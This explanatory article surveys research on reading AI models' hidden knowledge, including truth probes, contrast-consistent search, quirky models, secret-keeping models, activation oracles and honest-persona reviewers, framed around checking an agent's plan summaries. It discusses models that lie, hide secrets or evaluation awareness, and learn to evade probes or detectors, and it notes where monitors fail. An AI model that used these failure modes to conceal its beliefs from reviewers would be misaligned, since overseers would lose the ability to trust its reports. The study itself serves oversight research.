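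The number of fakes depends partly on how developers use the detector. Roger and colleagues mainly want to use it during training, to avoid rewarding plans that tamper. They can accept some mistakes if training gradually makes tampering rarer, and in the vault this could reduce the 2,000 fakes to 20. But training could also teach the planner to produce the kinds of fakes the detector misses, and the detector would then catch less than 90 per cent of all fakes. The 2023 experiments don't show which would happen, because they used fixed datasets in which no AI was trying to avoid detection.

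## Quirky language models: a correct belief behind a wrong answer

Several of the tampering detectors used probes, but only to tell whether a set of measurements came out right for the usual reason. Other researchers have used probes to look for a more general signal in a model's activations that indicates whether a statement is true. If a probe could find this signal, a reviewer could use the probe to check each claim in a plan summary, including claims the model had learned to get wrong.

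### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For every word or piece of a word, each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes it on to the next layer. A linear probe takes the list from one layer, usually for the last word, and never sees the text itself. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

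Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations, w₁, w₂ and so on are the probe's weights, and b is a constant. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−score) then turns the score into a probability.

For example, a probe for an imaginary model with only two activations might have weights of 1.5 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. A statement with activations 2 and 1 scores 1.5, which corresponds to an 82 per cent probability that it is true. A statement with activations 0.5 and 2 scores −1.75, which corresponds to 15 per cent. To train the probe, researchers run statements they can label through the model and adjust the probe's weights, leaving the model unchanged, until the probabilities match the labels. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction if true statements lie further along it than false ones.

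*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces linear probes to Alain and Bengio, who used them to predict image classes from the activations of vision models. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell applied the technique to predict whether statements were true.

Probes fall outside the 2026 impossibility theorems, which cover only training that depends on a model's answers. But access to activations is not enough, because ARC's reporter also had access to the predictor's internal computation and could still ignore most of it and simulate a person. A linear probe only adds up weighted numbers, so it is too simple to work out what a person would conclude from a video.

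But if the model has computed what a person would conclude, its activations also contain that conclusion, and a probe may be able to read it as easily as the truth. Representing what people believe would help a model predict human writing, which it is trained to do. Labels can't separate those beliefs from the truth, just as they couldn't separate ARC's two reporters.

### Searching for truth without labels

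*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that uses no human labels. It relies instead on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The method turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for each. It then subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect which word comes last. The probe gives a probability p⁺ that the "Yes" text is true and p⁻ that the "No" text is true. Training minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over all the pairs:

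consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the confidence loss pushes one of the probabilities towards zero.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
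| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so CCS can separate the texts into two groups without showing which group is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment was more accurate, though they also describe a way to choose without labels.

The researchers tested CCS on ten datasets covering topics such as film reviews, short stories and common sense. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one option, and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained on the correct labels. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the questions.

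In the test most relevant to hidden knowledge, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one. This reduced the accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS stayed high, at 83.8 per cent. The misleading examples had little effect on most of the other models. Correctly answered examples had a similar effect to wrong ones, so UnifiedQA may have done worse because the prompt was unusual, rather than because it was imitating mistakes despite having the knowledge to answer correctly. Burns and colleagues did not test models that were actively lying.

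### Other features that fit the same loss

Burns and colleagues had argued that few features of a model other than truth would satisfy these consistency conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy them perfectly. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question with an even number of letters, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for every other question. Both losses would be zero, although the probe's outputs would depend only on the number of letters, not on which answer is correct.

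The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it. Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens in practice by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. They then trained CCS and two simpler methods, which group activations without using consistency, on the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. All three methods fell to 50 per cent accuracy on whether the review was positive. The two simpler methods mostly learned to distinguish "Banana" from "Shed", as did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly.

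Real plans often contain opinions, even though they don't end in random words. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated whether she thought the review was positive. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, a few worked examples showed that Alice always misclassifies texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism, and the prompt didn't give her answer to the final question. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted the answer she would give, while the simpler methods usually gave the right answer.

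Farquhar and colleagues caution that when the prompt stated Alice's opinion, the probes may not have tracked anyone's opinion, but only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in hers matched the word at the end. Their broader argument doesn't depend on this case. A capable model can represent what many different people believe, and each person's beliefs will be roughly consistent. Adding more consistency conditions therefore won't necessarily distinguish the model's own view of a plan from its forecast of what the reviewer will think.

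Labels rule out features such as "Banana", but a probe can still learn others. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes results from the pair's earlier paper, *Still no lie detector for language models*. Azaria and Mitchell's labelled data contained statements such as "Penguins can fly" but no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probes had trained on some other negated sentences. CCS was also unreliable on negations.

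Farquhar and colleagues found that a probe trained on labels worked well in all their experiments. But training such a probe for ELK requires labels for what the model knows, not just what the labeller knows, and there is no established way to produce them. Researchers therefore needed models that gave wrong answers to questions where the researchers could be fairly sure what the right answer was and that the model could work it out.

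### Alice, Bob and the missing truth

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built such models by fine-tuning language models on 12 datasets of questions, including arithmetic, geography and science. They trained the models to give the correct answer when the prompt contained the name Alice, and the answer produced by an unreliable rule when it contained the name Bob. EleutherAI explains that Bob always uses the same fallible method and is sometimes right. In an invented example, Bob checks a sum by looking only at its last digit, so he accepts both 17 + 25 = 42, which is right, and 17 + 25 = 52, which is wrong.

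A model that has learned both roles can work out the correct answer, because it gives that answer when it speaks as Alice. To test whether it still represents the correct answer when it speaks as Bob, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on prompts with Alice's name and applied them to prompts with Bob's. In the training prompts, the correct answer and the model's answer are almost always the same, so a probe could learn to predict either, but the two can differ in Bob's prompts. These possibilities correspond to a direct translator and a simulator, except that the simulator here would imitate the character in the prompt and not a human reviewer.

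The probes' outputs usually matched the truth, whatever the model was about to output, especially in the middle layers. Burns and colleagues had found a similar pattern in UnifiedQA, where the misleading examples made CCS less accurate on the later part of the network but not on the earlier part. A plausible explanation is that a model first computes several facts about a question, including the right answer, and then selects its words in the later layers.

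Mallen and colleagues compared seven kinds of linear probe. The best was logistic regression on contrast pairs, which uses the same pairs of texts as CCS but trains on labels. They measured how much of the truth a probe recovers by comparing it with the model's own answers:

share recovered = (probe's AUROC with Bob − answers' AUROC with Bob) / (answers' AUROC with Alice − answers' AUROC with Bob)

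The best probe recovered 89 per cent of the difference in AUROC between Bob's answers and Alice's, where 0 per cent means doing no better than Bob's answers and 100 per cent means doing as well as Alice's. For example, if the model's answers had an AUROC of 0.95 as Alice and 0.45 as Bob (invented figures), the probe's AUROC would be about 0.90.

The experiment also tested mechanistic anomaly detection, with Alice's prompts as the trusted cases and no true answers for Bob's. The detector distinguished the untruthful cases with an AUROC of 0.95. A flag like this would give a reviewer reason to distrust a plan summary, but it wouldn't show which claim was wrong. The score may overstate how well the method works, because the name in the prompt itself changes the activations, and a detector could respond to that instead of to Bob's way of answering.

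### From easy questions to hard ones

When Mallen and colleagues trained the best probe on easy questions and tested it on harder ones, it recovered 75 per cent of the difference. With the same invented figures, its AUROC would be about 0.83.

This is the result that matters most for reviewing plans, because reviewers can only label plans they understand. An engineer can label claims about a hundred small repairs, but nobody can label enough 600-command database moves to train a probe on them, so a probe trained on the repairs has to work on the moves too.

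Recovering 75 per cent is much better than believing Bob, but it would leave a reviewer with many errors. Suppose the probe's scores for true and false claims form two bell curves of equal width. A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 that caught 95 per cent of false claims would also flag about 45 per cent of true ones. With an AUROC of 0.83, it would flag about 63 per cent. A reviewer could still use such a probe to choose which claims to investigate first.

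In some ways the test was also easier than plan review would be. The experimenters could answer the hard questions, which used the same concepts as the easy ones, so larger sums test whether a probe works on harder questions but not whether it works under an ontology mismatch. The models were also trained to give correct answers as Alice, whereas a model trained only to write summaries that satisfy reviewers might represent the truth less clearly. And training never rewarded these models for hiding the truth from a probe.

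### Truth probes under changed conditions

Negation has remained a useful test because it changes a statement's truth with a single word. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple facts at each layer of a model. From the fourth layer on, the probes were almost perfect on statements similar to their training data. But between the fourth and tenth layers, they got the negated versions almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. Probes in the middle layers handled the negations well. Someone who tested only on plain statements would have had no reason to prefer the middle layers.

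A similar reversal occurs with numbers. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares probes from an earlier study by Marks and Tegmark with a classifier that sees only a statement's wording. The classifier was trained on statements that one number is larger than another, and it got every case wrong when tested on statements that one number is smaller. It may have learned something like "true if the big number comes first", which is backwards for the new statements. The probe did almost as badly on a model with 13 billion parameters, where it was right only 7 per cent of the time. On a model with 70 billion, it was right 55 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. But the probes transferred from statements about cities to their negations better than wording alone would explain.

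Plan summaries differ from short factual statements in style, subject and length. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that the truth direction for medical questions stayed mostly intact between formal and everyday language, but not between different collections of questions, even when both came from medical exams. The paper also cites work by Obeso and colleagues in which probes trained on long texts worked on short answers, but not the reverse. Short claims, however, would be much easier for reviewers to label. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also reports that activation probes for monitoring Google's Gemini models perform poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

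Whether a probe works also depends on the kind of falsehood. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B. They scored above 0.95 within each dataset, and probes trained on any of five kinds of truth worked well on the other four. But they failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A plan summary that reports what the reviewer would like to believe is close to this kind of lie. The failure was smaller in the base model, before the further training that turns it into a chat assistant. That training seems to make the model represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods, so a probe that works on a base model may need retesting on the assistant.

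The quirky models' answers followed simple rules. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested detectors on 13 models trained to hold one belief and state another. These models reason in writing before they answer, so Cooney could verify their hidden beliefs. When prompts led 31 ordinary models to lie, detectors that used activations did better on more capable models. These detectors did much worse on the 13 trained models. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still performed well, with an accuracy of 0.82 when both classes were weighted equally. Part of the judge's advantage came from how the test models were selected, which favoured beliefs visible in the reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

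Developers can also train a model to defeat a particular probe. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) includes a model trained this way, and recommends using its method as one signal in an audit, alongside other checks. If developers rewarded an agent whenever a probe accepted its plan summaries, the agent could learn to evade the probe even though nobody intended it.

### MechELK and the answer it needs in advance

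Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, propose changing a model's activations, not just reading them, so that the model outputs the hidden answer. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from a large set. Their method first finds the features that differ most between the text with the correct answer and the texts with wrong ones. It then nudges the activations along each of these features and keeps the features that make the correct answer more likely. It adds these to the activations and records the model's output.

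Park and colleagues report that MechELK averages 84.7 per cent accuracy on three benchmarks, one of them based on the quirky models, compared with 78.5 per cent for CCS. But every step that selects features uses the correct answer to the question the model is about to answer. The method then pushes the model towards that answer, so it is not surprising that the model often gives it. A reviewer who already had the correct answer would not need the method. One way to test how much this explains the results would be to supply a wrong answer as if it were correct and see whether MechELK elicits that too.

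These results come from a single preprint that contains errors. The six results in its main table average 83.4 per cent for MechELK and 74.0 per cent for CCS, which doesn't match the abstract, and the paper credits CCS to Mallen and colleagues instead of Burns and colleagues. The idea of checking whether a feature affects a model's answers is still useful, but these numbers are not evidence that anyone can recover an answer that reviewers don't have.

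### When a direction counts as a belief

A probe that accurately predicts the truth might still be detecting something other than what the model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for treating an internal representation as a belief. Each can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open the possibility that nothing in a language model meets them.

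The first requirement is accuracy on questions where the model ought to know the answer. This is hard to test for the claims that matter in plan review. Herrmann and Levinstein would test only on settled facts, because someone has to know the right answers, and they exclude predictions, such as those about the economic effects of climate change. Most claims in a plan summary are also predictions. True statements about settled facts are usually also easy to look up, so a probe with a perfect score on them could be tracking either "true" or "true and easy to look up".

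Coherence requires the representation to be logically consistent. If a probe finds that the model believes "the backups will survive", it should also find that the model disbelieves "the backups will not survive", and rewording the sentence shouldn't change the result. Reviewers can test this without knowing what will happen to the backups. Farquhar and colleagues' results show that coherence isn't sufficient, because a representation of Alice's opinion can be just as coherent.

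Uniformity means that the same way of reading the representation works across subjects. Reviewers need this property to train a probe on small repairs and then use it on a database move. The failures on new collections of exam questions are evidence against uniformity, at least for simple probes at a single layer. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a better method might read from different places for different sentences and still be uniform, if a general rule determined where to read.

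The last requirement is use, meaning that the model relies on the representation to decide what to output. Marks and Tegmark tested this by altering a model's activations along the truth direction and checking whether its judgements of statements changed. Quirky models may not meet this requirement. A probe may find the correct answer while the model answers as Bob, but if the model gets its reply entirely from Bob's rule, the correct answer may have no effect on the reply. It would then be a by-product of the computation, unlike the true beliefs a liar uses to choose a lie, and probably shouldn't be called a belief.

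The same kind of intervention could link a planner's belief to its choice of action. Suppose a probe indicates that an agent expects command 540 to delete the backups, although the agent wrote in its summary that they are safe. Researchers could shift the activations towards "the backups will survive" and have the agent draft the plan again. If the original plan included an earlier step to copy the backups elsewhere and the new plan doesn't, this would be evidence that the agent was acting on what the probe detected. If the plan stays the same, the agent may not care about the backups, or the probe may have found a feature that the agent doesn't use in planning.

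## Models trained to keep a secret: reading activations in words

A probe can find the correct answer inside a quirky model that replies as Bob, but the model may not use that answer. Researchers have since built models that must use a hidden fact to do their task but deny knowing it. An auditor, either a person or another model, then tries to discover the fact. The experimenters planted it, so they can tell whether the auditor is right.

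A planner would be in a similar position to a model trained to keep a secret if it considered some consequence when choosing its steps but left that consequence out of its plan summary. Researchers have also used these secret-keeping models to test activation readers, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations. An activation reader is more flexible than a probe because it can answer many different questions in words, while a probe only gives a score for the one question it was trained on.

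### Three kinds of secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of secret-keeping models.

| Family | What the model knows | How it uses this | Where it learned this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A secret word: "gold", "moon" or "flag" | It gives hints about the word without saying it | Example hints that never contained the word |
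| Secret side constraint | An extra instruction, such as to reply in Polish | It follows the instruction while answering the user | The prompt, which contains the instruction in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as plain characters |
| User gender | Whether the user is male or female | It gives advice that fits | Example answers that all suited one gender |

The training data also included conversations in which someone presses the model for its secret and the model doesn't reveal it. To check that the models had learned their secrets, Cywiński and colleagues gave them tasks that required the hidden fact. The trained models did much better than the original models, and about as well as models given the secret in their prompt.

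The auditor was a smaller language model, because people will probably have to use weaker systems to oversee advanced ones. Cywiński and colleagues told it what kind of secret to look for and gave it one exchange with the secret-keeping model, along with the output of an elicitation method. It had one guess if the secret was a word or a gender and five if it was an instruction. The researchers compared its success with that of an auditor given the exchange without the elicitation output.

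Some prompts were ordinary requests, and the model's replies could contain clues. Others were direct demands for the secret. A refusal gave the auditor no clues, so the information had to come from the elicitation method.

### Having the model finish a sentence

The most successful methods needed no access to the model's internals. In one, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. In another, the assistant has just said that it can't reveal the secret but that the user can probably guess it. The auditor then begins the user's next message with "Yes, it's:", and the model continues it. Training to keep a secret may mainly affect what a model writes as the assistant, so the model may reveal the secret when it writes as the user.

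When the secret was demanded directly, both methods let the auditor succeed more than 90 per cent of the time with the side constraint and user gender models, but they did much worse on Taboo. Cywiński and colleagues think this is because training had strongly suppressed one English word. The success rate rose notably when they also asked for the word in another language. Neither showing the model many examples of assistants revealing secrets nor adding random noise to its activations helped much.

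These results suggest that a model's denial can be fairly easy to bypass. Someone reviewing a plan could try the same method by starting the model's answer with words such as "One consequence I left out is". But every model that Cywiński and colleagues audited had a secret, so their success rates don't show how often a prewritten opening would lead a model with nothing to hide to invent something.

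The researchers also tried two tools that read a model's internal activations. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer, which shows which words the model would rate most likely if it stopped there. Sparse autoencoders supplied either descriptions of the active features or words related to them. On ordinary prompts, both tools improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same information from the original models did not help, except slightly with the Base64 instructions, which the original model could already partly decode.

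These tools still helped with the side constraint and user gender models on direct demands, though less than the prewritten openings did, and they mostly failed on Taboo. A model can refuse to name a word without thinking about it, so its activations during a refusal may not contain the word. Similarly, an agent's activations while it writes "the backups are safe" may contain little of the reasoning that led it to conclude they aren't. A reviewer might have to examine activations from an earlier moment, without knowing which one.

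An earlier draft of the paper reported much better results for these tools on Taboo. Its models had trained only on the game, which biased their activations towards the secret and made it unrealistically easy to find. Cywiński and colleagues then added ten times as much ordinary chat to the training data.

### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model's behaviour and can be switched off.

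To use the oracle, an auditor runs the model under study on some text and records its activations at one layer. The auditor then gives the oracle a prompt with the layer's number, a row of question marks as placeholders, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Early in the oracle's computation, a recorded activation is added at each placeholder according to the formula

h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|,

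where h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, v is the recorded activation, and the bars stand for length. Suppose v is (3, 4), which has length 5, and h has length 10. Dividing v by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), and multiplying by 10 gives (6, 8), which is the amount added to h. The recorded activation therefore contributes its direction, at a strength the oracle can handle.

The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds. In some, it answers questions about the instructions a model was following, such as what tone they required. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true. In the rest, it predicts the words just before or just after the ones the activations came from. Trainers can produce this last kind from any text without labelling it.

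Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles only on activations from the original models, then applied them to secret-keeping models without further training. On direct demands for the secret, an oracle identified the side constraint 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier method that reads internals. On Taboo, the scores were 21 per cent and 4 per cent. Oracles also matched or beat the best text-only method on two of the three families. They needed only one question, while the earlier methods used procedures designed for each task.

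Another experiment tested whether oracles could find facts that appeared nowhere in the text. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the biographies of 100 invented people, then gave them only the words "My name is" and one of the names. An oracle then had to use the activations to state a fact about that person, such as their favourite food. With publicly available models, oracles were right about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the same models without oracle training. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, the figure was 35 per cent. The oracles had not trained on the biographies, so they must have got some of the information from the activations.

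An oracle that is right 21 per cent of the time is wrong about four times in five. Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrongly, and that oracles answer even when they have little information because nobody trained them to express uncertainty.

### Rebuilding activations from a description

An oracle is trained on answers drawn from what its trainers already know about a text, but nobody has a correct description of everything an activation encodes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a way to train an activation reader without such a description.

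In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Kantamneni, kitft and colleagues train two copies of a language model together. One copy, the verbalizer, describes an activation in words. The other, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from that description alone. Both learn by reinforcement learning, with accurate reconstruction as the goal.

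Suppose an activation has only three numbers, 4, 1 and 0.2. The reconstructor produces 3.8, 1.1 and 0 from one description. The differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, and their squares add up to 0.09. It produces 1, 3 and 0 from another description, and the squared differences add up to 13.04. Training would favour the first description, which evidently contains more information about the activation.

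But the first description might still omit information a reviewer needs. If the third number represents the plan's deletion of the backups, leaving it out adds only 0.04 to the error. The squares of all the activation's numbers add up to 17.04, so a description can allow a very accurate reconstruction without mentioning the deletion.

ARC's objection to similar contest entries applies here. A verbalizer and a reconstructor trained together could develop a code, for example by giving a special meaning to an ordinary phrase. The description could then read well and still mislead a person. Kantamneni and colleagues report that their descriptions read as plausible interpretations and become more informative during training, by their own measurements. Rewording the descriptions could reveal a code, because a reconstructor that relied on exact phrases would do worse.

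Even without a code, a verbalizer could help the reconstructor by repeating the text the model had been reading. The reconstructor is a copy of the same model, so it could work out much of the activation by reading that text. In plan review, such a description would restate the plan, which the reviewer already has.

### A second personality that reviews the first

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, gave a model an "honest persona" in an adapter. The ordinary model first answers the user with the adapter off. The adapter is then switched on, and the persona writes a review of the answer that ends in "pass" or "fail". Neither the user nor the ordinary model sees the review, so developers can make the persona as suspicious as they like without changing the model's answers.

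Dietz and colleagues recognised the danger of training a human simulator. If someone who saw only the answers could have written all the training reviews, the persona could match them most easily by imitating that person. The researchers therefore had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write the reviews with extra information. For example, the model being reviewed might assess an essay twice, once under instructions to avoid upsetting the user and once under instructions simply to be helpful. Claude saw both answers and knew which instructions had produced each. But the persona could still learn to simulate a better-informed observer, which is also the problem with the labels from ARC's vault operator.

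The main test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to please an imaginary reward model and never to admit it. The reward model has invented preferences, such as for country populations in brackets, and half of the answers in the test showed one of them.

| Reviewer | Biased answers flagged | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test model, reviewing itself | 0% | 100% | 50% |
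| The original Llama, as an outsider | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Honest persona, best version | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Honest persona, with the original activations kept | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

The paper's abstract compares the persona's 96 per cent with a figure near zero. The near-zero figure is the share of biased answers the model admits to, whereas the 96 per cent is an average over biased and clean answers. Measured by that average, the persona scores 46 points higher than self-review and about 24 points higher than the outsider.

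The persona often named the invented preference behind an answer, which the outsider could not have known. A version whose training left out all topics related to exploiting rewards did equally well. These results are good evidence that the adapter gave access to knowledge stored in the test model's weights, but weaker evidence that the persona reported what the model was computing when it wrote the answer. A reviewer who knew the list of preferences could compare each answer with it, and the persona may have done the same. Giving an outside reviewer the list would show how much of the improvement comes from knowing the preferences. The best version also rereads the whole conversation with the adapter on, which changes the activations, and the version that kept the original activations did worse.

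In a smaller experiment, Dietz and colleagues tried to measure how much the persona relied on superficial cues. When they mismatched instructions and answers, accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points for a persona trained on its own model's answers, and by 4.5 points for one trained on another model's answers, which it therefore had no memory of producing. Dietz and colleagues attribute the 4.7-point difference to the model's knowledge of its own reasoning. This assumes that both personas relied equally on superficial cues, and they call the result approximate.

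The persona was very bad at detecting made-up statistics unless it had trained on them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a number without representing it as false. A persona can't report a mistake in a plan if the planner didn't represent it as a mistake.

### Reading the activations or guessing from the text

An activation contains a lot of information about the text that led to it, so an activation reader can work out roughly what the text was and then answer as anyone who had read it would. Researchers call this text inversion. It corresponds to the human simulator, with the text in place of the camera's video. Much of an oracle's training rewards text inversion, because the text determines the answers to many of the training questions.

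Text inversion is especially misleading when a plan summary hides something. Suppose an agent writes that the backups are safe while it expects to lose them. A reader that reconstructs that sentence from the activations and treats it as true will report that the backups are safe, and the reviewer may take this as independent confirmation from inside the model.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark that tries to account for text inversion. In one test, an oracle gets activations from the same words in different contexts, and its answers should change with the context. They also changed how oracles are trained. A language model splits another model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part that is hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle must answer it using activations from the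 first part.

This new set of questions produced the largest improvement. The chance-adjusted benchmark score rose from 0.244 to 0.435 when the questions were combined with activations from more layers, text written by the model under study, and a stronger injection. The new oracles give more specific answers, but they still often make things up.

Early in their project, Bauer and colleagues also trained a model that received the preceding text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well as an oracle. They are too unsure of this result to present it as strong evidence. If it held up across all tasks, it would undermine the case for using oracles as monitors, because someone monitoring an agent would learn as much from a model that read the agent's text. An oracle could still help locate information inside a model.

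### How confident an oracle should be

In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested whether anything distinguishes an oracle's right answers from its wrong ones. They used Taboo models with 20 different secret words. They took the activations from the user's prompt, such as "Hint me", before the model had given any hints, so an oracle that only reconstructed this text could be right at most one time in twenty.

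They asked each oracle to state its confidence from 0 to 100. As a second measure of confidence, they asked it the same question 20 times and counted how often it gave its most common answer. The table includes the AUROC of each measure, which here is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Model | Correct in free text | Correct when choosing from 20 words | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of agreement |
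|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 |

The stated confidence was useless, since the oracle for Gemma-2-9B answered "100" almost every time. Agreement between repeated answers was much more informative. In a similar test, Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle each question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight attempts agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6 to 94.3 per cent, but left only about a fifth of the cases with an answer.

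Oracles were right more often when they had to choose from the 20 possible words than when they answered in free text. Most of their wrong free-text answers were generic words outside that list, such as "secret" or "password", which had displaced the real one. A reviewer who can list a plan's likely harms should therefore ask about each one, as well as asking an open-ended question about what might go wrong.

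Torrielli and colleagues consider the case with no list and no labelled examples the most important one for auditing, because an auditor looking for a hidden goal doesn't know in advance what that goal is. Agreement can still help the auditor decide which answers to check first, but it won't expose an oracle that makes the same mistake every time, such as one whose answers always follow a reassuring summary.

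### Blind spots from specialised training

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the suspect model's own activations gave worse results, though an auditor might expect better ones. They trained Taboo models with five secret words, then trained oracles on activations from these models. Every oracle had the same training questions and answers, and only the source of the activations differed.

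The clearest results came from models that were trained only on the game and gave helpful hints. An oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for oracles trained on models with other secrets and 35 per cent for oracles trained on models with the same secret. An oracle trained on the "leaf" model was bad at reporting "leaf" but could report "moon", even when one model was hiding both words. All the oracles did worse on models that had learned to refuse more firmly, and the differences between the oracles were smaller.

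A probe could still find the secret word in the oracle's activations, so the oracle had not lost the information. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the effects of training from some of the oracle's middle layers, it became more likely to name the word again. The blind spot therefore seems to arise where the oracle turns what it has read into an answer.

The oracle may have learned to ignore "leaf" because it was present throughout the activations in training but was never the answer to a question. If so, the same could happen to an oracle trained on an agent with a persistent hidden goal. The goal would be present in every example, but no training answer would mention it because the trainers don't know about it.

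These experiments used one small model and five words, so the effect may be smaller with other models or words. The 94 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 21 per cent that Karvonen and colleagues reported, because models trained only on the game are easier to read. But the results show that a reader can have the relevant information and fail to report it, the same failure that auditors want it to find in other models.

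### A belief that changes from one prompt to the next

In most of these tests, the secret stays the same in every conversation, whereas a planner's expectations change with each plan. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) presents a test closer to the planner's case, in which a model judges for each prompt whether someone is evaluating it but doesn't put that judgement into words.

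To create an answer key for what the model had judged, the researchers trained it to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated. The model learned this from about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that do the same. Further training removed most mentions of evaluation and of the sign from its written reasoning. The sign appeared on 99.7 per cent of questions from MMLU, a well-known exam-style benchmark, but on almost none when the instructions stated that the model was not being evaluated.

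Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They used probes, an activation oracle and the Jacobian Lens, which estimates how an activation affects the words a model may later produce. All three tools were built from the original model, without information about what the sign meant. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.66 across four sets of prompts, the best version of the Jacobian Lens 0.72, and the best oracle question 0.63. The same model without oracle training reached 0.58, so the training added little. On one of the four sets, the selected versions of all three tools did about as well as guessing.

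These figures may even overstate performance, because Donnelly and colleagues picked the best of many versions after seeing the results. On one set of prompts, the first word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.97, so a tool that picked up only that word could appear to detect the model's judgement there.

Some of the poor performance may be due to the answer key, because the sign mostly tracks whether a prompt looks like a test question. It rarely appeared in tasks where the model used tools, even when the instructions stated that the model was being evaluated. The activations may also have been recorded before the model made its judgement. Even so, this was an easy case in some ways, since the model relied on obvious cues and the auditors knew exactly what to ask.

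### From a planted secret to the consequence of a plan

Unlike a secret word, which is a single fact that the model needs repeatedly, the consequence of a plan may never be represented in one place. In the database example, command 212 changes a setting that makes command 540 delete the backups. The agent's activations might represent the new setting while it processes command 212, and a routine deletion of old files while it processes command 540. If the agent never connects the two, even a perfect activation reader could report both facts but would find no expectation about the backups. If the agent connects them in its written reasoning, a reviewer may be able to find the conclusion there without an activation reader. Activation readers would help most when the agent draws the conclusion but doesn't write it down.

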